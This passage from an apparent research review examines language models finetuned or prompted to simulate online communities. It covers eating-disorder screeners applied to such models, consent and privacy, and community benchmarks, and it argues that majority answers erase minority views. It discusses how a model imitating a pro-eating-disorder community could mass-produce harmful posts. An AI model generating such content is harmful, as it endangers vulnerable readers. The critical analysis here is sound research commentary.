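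No community members took the screener, so the models' scores can only be compared with other people's. D'Adamo, Smolar and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence, characteristics, and correlates of probable avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder*, analysed 50,082 US adults who took it online. On the Weight Concerns Scale, those with probable anorexia averaged 78.2, those at risk of an eating disorder 65.0, and those at low or no risk 28.2. Four of the six models scored well below the low-risk group. The usual cut-off for high risk is 47, according to Radunz, Jabs and colleagues (2026), in *The weight concerns scale in Australian adolescents*, and the girls in their sample averaged 39.7. Even the pro-eating-disorder model scored below that cut-off, and its score was closer to the Australian girls' average than to that of the at-risk adults. The comparison is rough, because people who seek out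 a screener aren't typical and a model's score combines its most common answers instead of averaging over people. But it suggests that the scores can at best rank communities, not measure how ill their members are.

The screener's accuracy with people doesn't carry over to models. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* reports that it detects between 55% and 90% of cases, depending on the disorder, but those figures describe individuals answering about themselves. Radunz and colleagues found that the Weight Concerns Scale works differently even between boys and girls. A community also has no single state of health. If a third of its members were seriously ill, the majority vote would hide them even if the model captured the community perfectly. The spread of the 50 replies might have been more informative than the majority answer.

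To validate the method, researchers would need to give the screener to volunteers from each community and check whether the models' answers rank the communities in the same order as the volunteers' answers. With only six communities, this comparison would provide preliminary evidence.

Chu and colleagues conjecture that the keto community "may serve as a gateway to EDs" (eating disorders). They cite earlier studies that link restrictive diets to eating disorders, but their own evidence is one model's answers, including those on the unusable fourth criterion. Someone on a diet might well say that weight matters a lot and that gaining three pounds would be unwelcome, even without an eating disorder. Testing the conjecture would require following users over time to see whether people in keto circles move into pro-eating-disorder ones more often than similar people outside the keto community.

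### Consent, privacy and misuse

Chu and colleagues motivate their work by pointing out that anorexia is among the deadliest mental disorders and that taking part in pro-eating-disorder spaces raises the risk of illness. Members use coded language that outsiders and automated filters miss, so a tool that could interpret it could show moderators or health workers where to look. He and colleagues make a similar argument for diet forums on Reddit, where they hope models could give public health officials early warning of harmful advice.

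Most of the people whose posts train the models don't know it. Both papers respond by anonymising posts and studying groups instead of individuals, and He and colleagues promise to seek explicit consent where possible. This protects individuals better than diagnosing them one by one from their posts would, but it doesn't settle whether they consent. When Reddit moderators deleted the researchers' survey questions, they were arguably refusing on the forum's behalf, yet researchers can still get answers from a digital twin of the forum. Anonymising posts may not be enough either, because some of the tweets disclose diagnoses and personal struggles, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could piece together who wrote them.

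Labeling a whole community also labels members who don't fit the description. Chu and colleagues warn that platforms might ban people or remove posts unjustly, and that users who expect psychological profiling may censor themselves or leave. That would be a loss, because even pro-eating-disorder communities give some isolated people support they don't find elsewhere. Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Doctors have historically underdiagnosed eating disorders in Black and Hispanic adolescents, and a model could inherit that bias. The researchers want human moderators to review what the models flag, but this would help only if the moderators had better evidence than the model's score.

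A model that writes convincingly as a pro-eating-disorder community is also a risk, because it can produce harmful posts in any quantity, and advertisers could use its output to target vulnerable people. Chu and colleagues say they'll share code only with researchers who have legitimate purposes, although the paper's first page gives a GitHub address for its data and code. Münker and colleagues, who modelled individual users and worried about impersonation, withheld both their data and their fitted models. They argue that the tension is unavoidable, since proving that a simulation is realistic requires real people's data, and a successful simulation is a convincing replica of those people.

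The benefits and risks come largely from different parts of the method. Chu and colleagues found the dangerous community by clustering retweets and summarising a few hundred posts, before finetuning any model. A platform could do the same without building a model that imitates the community's members. To justify its risks, the finetuned model would have to add something, such as explaining new coded language to moderators or giving screening results that match members' own answers. So far nobody has tested whether it can do either.

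## Benchmarks across many communities and their bearing on pluralistic alignment

Together, the two central papers model only 14 communities (eight subreddits and six clusters of Twitter users). Later benchmarks cover dozens or even thousands. Several also replace GPT-4o's answers with evidence of what members did, such as voting on a comment or reacting to a news story.

### STEER-BENCH

Chen and colleagues, including He and Lerman, reused the Reddit pipeline on 30 pairs of subreddits with contrasting outlooks, such as r/Parenting and r/childfree. They used posts and comments from 2024, which were less likely to be in the models' training data. They also called the forums "r/A" and "r/B" in the prompt to stop GPT-4o from using what it had learned about them in training. This helps, but a model given 50 comments from r/vegan can probably still identify the subreddit.

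This produced 5,552 test items, or about 2,776 questions with one reference answer per forum. Sampling error is therefore much less of a problem than it was in 2024. At 65% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.6 points, or somewhat more because the items come in groups. Chen and colleagues tested 13 models, all of them now old, in five settings. These are the accuracies for three of the models:

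| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about the community | 54.9% | 54.3% | 51.7% |
| 12 examples on other topics | 58.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Forum's name | 60.7% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| 12 examples on the same topic | 64.3% | 60.2% | 60.7% |
| Name and same-topic examples | 64.6% | 59.8% | 61.0% |

With no information about the community, a score of 54.9% is well above the 25% expected from guessing because a model that doesn't know which forum it is answering for can still be right about one of the two. If the forums' answers always differed, it could average 50% by always picking one forum's answer. The gain over the score without community information is therefore more useful. For Llama-3.3-70B, the best model, that gain is about 10 points, and the forum's name alone provides about 6 of them.

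Same-topic examples have an unfair advantage because three of the 12 in each prompt come from the same GPT-4o reply as the test question. GPT-4o wrote four replies per topic, each with three example pairs and two test questions based on the same comments. Examples on other topics lack this advantage, and they raised Llama's score by only 3 points and slightly lowered Claude's.

Chen and colleagues also finetuned five of the smaller models. Most of them did better with in-context examples than with finetuning, the reverse of the 2024 result. Qwen2.5-14B scored 60.7% with same-topic examples and 56.5% after finetuning. Llama-3.2-3B did better with finetuning (37.7%) than with examples (34.0%), but both scores were below the 42.1% it got with no information about the community.

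The main difference from 2024 is probably the examples. The earlier prompts contained 300 raw comments, and Llama often gave irrelevant replies. The new ones contain 12 short question-and-answer pairs on the right topic. Adding more pairs makes little difference, as Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.2% with 12 and 62.6% with 36. Larger models generally score higher with examples, but size can't explain most of the reversal. Qwen2.5-7B is slightly smaller than the 2024 Llama, yet it did about as well with examples as with finetuning. A researcher who already has good question-and-answer pairs on a subject may not need to finetune, but such pairs may not exist for a subject the forum has barely discussed.

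Chen and colleagues report that human experts reach 81%, which would put the best model 16 points behind. The two figures aren't comparable, because the four volunteer annotators chose between two options and the models between four. The 81% also seems to be a mislabelled Cohen's kappa, since the body of the paper gives 0.815 as the kappa between GPT-4o's answers and the annotators' combined vote. That would mean about 91% raw agreement if both options were equally common. This agreement is good evidence that people who know the forums can tell which answer belongs to which forum, and it's a stronger check than the one in the 2024 paper, but it doesn't show how well people would do on the models' test.

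GPT-4o wrote both the examples and the reference answers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour models that resemble it. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family, did better than either Claude model, which is consistent with such a bias but doesn't prove it.

### Tests based on votes and reactions

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) takes its preferences from votes in 6,919 Reddit communities. Each question is a real post, and the options are real comments on it, about four on average. The model reads a profile of the community, which GPT-4o wrote from popular posts and comments, and tries to pick the comment that members liked best.

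The best of 17 models, a version of DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. DeepSeek-V3 had scored only about 31% on STEER-BENCH, which Chen and colleagues attributed to its training on mostly non-English text. That explanation is unlikely, given that it ranked first here. All the models were less accurate for communities with few subscribers.

The models did much better at identifying which community a set of votes came from. GPT-4o was correct 84% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the votes. It was mostly recognising the topic of the conversation, so the high score is little evidence that it understood what members preferred.

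The votes are a rough measure of opinion. Reddit publishes only a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, so a score of 5 could mean 10 up and 5 down, or 100 up and 95 down. Lin and Wei estimate the two counts from the proportion of upvotes on the whole post, then treat each comment's share of the estimated upvotes as its share of support. That share can misstate support because more people see early comments and a reader can upvote several.

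Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, tested whether models can recognise the comments a community likes, using 75,000 comments written in 15 subreddits in 2016 and 2017. Half were in the top 5% of their subreddit by score and half in the bottom 70%. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random comment from the top group above a random one from the bottom group, so random guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o reached at most 0.62, even when given the subreddit's description and the comment being answered. With the same information, two finetuned models about a hundredth of its estimated size reached 0.70 and 0.71. ModernBERT, a smaller text classifier, averaged 0.74 when the researchers trained a separate copy for each subreddit.

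With plain prompts, the large models rejected more than 80% of the comments that members had liked. GPT-4o often marked down short jokes and swearing, and it overrated confident but wrong answers in expert forums. These errors are a good reason to train on a community's own data, but a weaker reason to give each community its own model. A single ModernBERT trained on all 15 forums scored 0.73, so most of what it learned was common to all of them, though separate copies for each forum matched that score with about a fifteenth of the data each.

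In *Handle with Care*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) collected 9,947 popular comments from 207 subreddits on 2,166 news articles from 2020 that mentioned COVID-19. They then had two of Google's Gemini models write comments on the same articles, and used GPT-5 to label the attitude and tone of the real and generated comments.

Naming the subreddit helped the models match each community's overall traits, such as how negative it was on average, but helped much less with individual posts. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the community's attitude on 59% of posts without the name and 63% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 63% to 62%. Wen and colleagues call this a collapse, which seems too strong because even the most upvoted real comment matched the community's attitude on only 68% of posts.

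With the name, Gemini 3.1 Pro also matched the tone of 95 subreddits better and that of 75 worse. Each subreddit had only about 11 posts, so many of these changes could be due to chance.

In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) use such signals to train a model to prefer responses similar to those a community has accepted in similar conversations. They point out that silent readers, people who have left and marginalised members contribute nothing to this signal, although a model trained on it may affect them. Votes do reflect the preferences of some people who never write, but moderators decide what stays up, and already popular comments tend to attract more votes.

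### What a majority answer leaves out

Suppose members of r/RideToWork, an invented forum for bicycle commuters, oppose a helmet law by 55 to 45, and members of a second cycling forum oppose it by 95 to 5. If a model answers "oppose" for both forums, a test that counts only the majority answer will mark it correct both times. A city council that saw only those answers would think the forums agreed.

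Santurkar and colleagues used a measure that compares whole distributions, and it does detect the difference. The answer "oppose" scores 0.95 for the second forum and 0.55 for r/RideToWork. Taking the most common of 20 answers, as He and colleagues do, is also unreliable when opinion is closely divided. Even if a model reproduced the 55 to 45 split perfectly, a set of 20 answers would have a majority in favour of the law about 25% of the time and a tie about 16% of the time.

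Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reference answers may miss the diversity within each community. Reporting all 20 draws would capture that diversity only if the model's answers vary as much as the members' do.

### Comparisons with survey respondents

Research on surveys gives reason to doubt that they do. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and had the models answer as those people. Ziaei compared the spread of answers by dividing the models' standard deviation by the respondents', so a ratio of 1 means the same spread.

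Finetuning on other questions from the survey raised the best model's accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% but lowered the ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. For Nigeria the ratio was only 0.11, so the model gave nearly all Nigerians the same answers. Accuracy does not measure this failure. Giving everyone in a country that country's most common answer would have scored 63.2%, more than any model, with no variety within countries.

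Some loss of variety is normal when a model gives its most likely answer for each person. Drawing answers at random according to the model's own probabilities should restore that variety, but it raised the ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51. If community models behave the same way, reporting all 20 draws won't recover the minority view. Instruction tuning, which community models need to answer survey questions, also causes much of the loss. In Ziaei's tests, the ratio for one large Llama model fell from 1.22 to 0.59 after instruction tuning.

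A different training target can reduce the problem. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on the full spread of answers from 22 groups of Americans to 3,229 Pew questions. They minimised the average, over questions and groups, of

D(p‖m) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/m(a))

where p(a) is the share of a group that chose answer a, and m(a) is the probability the model gives it. Suppose a group opposes a helmet law by 55 to 45. A model that puts 95% on "oppose" gets a penalty of 0.69, while one that puts 55% on it gets no penalty.

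On new questions, this reduced the distance between the models' answers and the respondents' by 32 to 46% compared with the best prompting method. The largest model reached a distance of 0.094, compared with 0.178 for a uniform guess and 0.031 for resampling the respondents. The method also worked for groups missing from the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29.

Suh and colleagues also tested Modular Pluralism, which combines models trained on different communities' text. It picked the most common answer more often than prompting did, cutting the error rate from 72.7% to 55.6%. But the distance between its answers and the respondents' was 0.285, much worse than for a uniform guess. They didn't test Community-Cross-Instruct, though they cite it among methods that suffer from the uneven representation of groups online.

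Training on posts may still bring a model's answers closer to people's. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) finetuned four small models on posts from 25 clusters of social media users. They used the SimBench benchmark to compare the models' spread of answers with that of human respondents. Average scores rose for three of the models and fell slightly for the fourth, which had started well ahead. The respondents weren't the people who wrote the posts, so these results don't show that any model represented its own cluster.

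People who post on a forum aren't a representative sample of the public. Chen and colleagues note that Reddit users tend to speak English, be comfortable with technology, and come from certain regions and age groups. Even a perfect model of r/Conservative would therefore be a poor guide to what American conservatives think. Pollsters can correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but that requires knowing respondents' age or education, which Reddit accounts rarely reveal. Forum models are more useful for groups that pollsters don't reach, but the models' answers are also hardest to check for those groups.

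### The community as a middle level

Lin and Wei present the community as a "middle ground" between one model for everyone and one per person. A single model tends to override minority norms, while most individuals have too little data to train their own model, and building millions of models would be expensive. A community's members together provide enough data, and the Reddit models in the 2024 paper cost only a few dollars each.

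Lin and Wei also argue that community models can help predict individuals, since each person belongs to several communities. They finetuned a small model on community preferences and tested it on SocioBench, a benchmark of individual answers to sociological surveys. Finetuning did better than prompting with each person's demographic details. But they don't report a control model finetuned on similar material without the community information, so the gain may partly come from training in choosing between options.

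The main objection is that communities are divided. Lin and Wei's case relies on members having similar values, but the votes in their benchmark have an average entropy of 1.54 bits, about the same as an even split between three options. Part of this spread comes from how they chose the options, which had to differ in popularity and sentiment. Even so, the figure is weak evidence that members mostly agree. A community model can overlook the minority within a forum, just as a single model overlooks minorities in society. The weak results for small communities are another problem, because a general model is most likely to overlook these groups.

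A community model is still worth having when the alternative is a single average for everyone, provided that it shows disagreement within the community. If it gives only the majority's answer, it mostly repeats the problem of averaging within each community.

### Describing a community and serving it

Even an accurate model only describes a community. Chen and colleagues aim to measure whether models can reflect communities' perspectives, "not to endorse or critique them". Gerard and Volkova also treat acceptance as a description of how people behave, and warn that their method reproduces harmful norms along with other norms. They tested it on eating disorder communities, where judges rated replies for relevance and authenticity, but a reply can do well on both and still harm the person who reads it.

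Serving a community means helping its members, including those who disagree with the majority. An assistant that always argued against helmet laws would reflect the majority view on r/RideToWork but be of little use to a member who wanted to weigh the evidence. In a pro-eating-disorder community, the most helpful model might sound nothing like the members.

Gerard and Volkova advise against using their method across a whole platform and recommend consulting the people affected before deploying it in a sensitive community.
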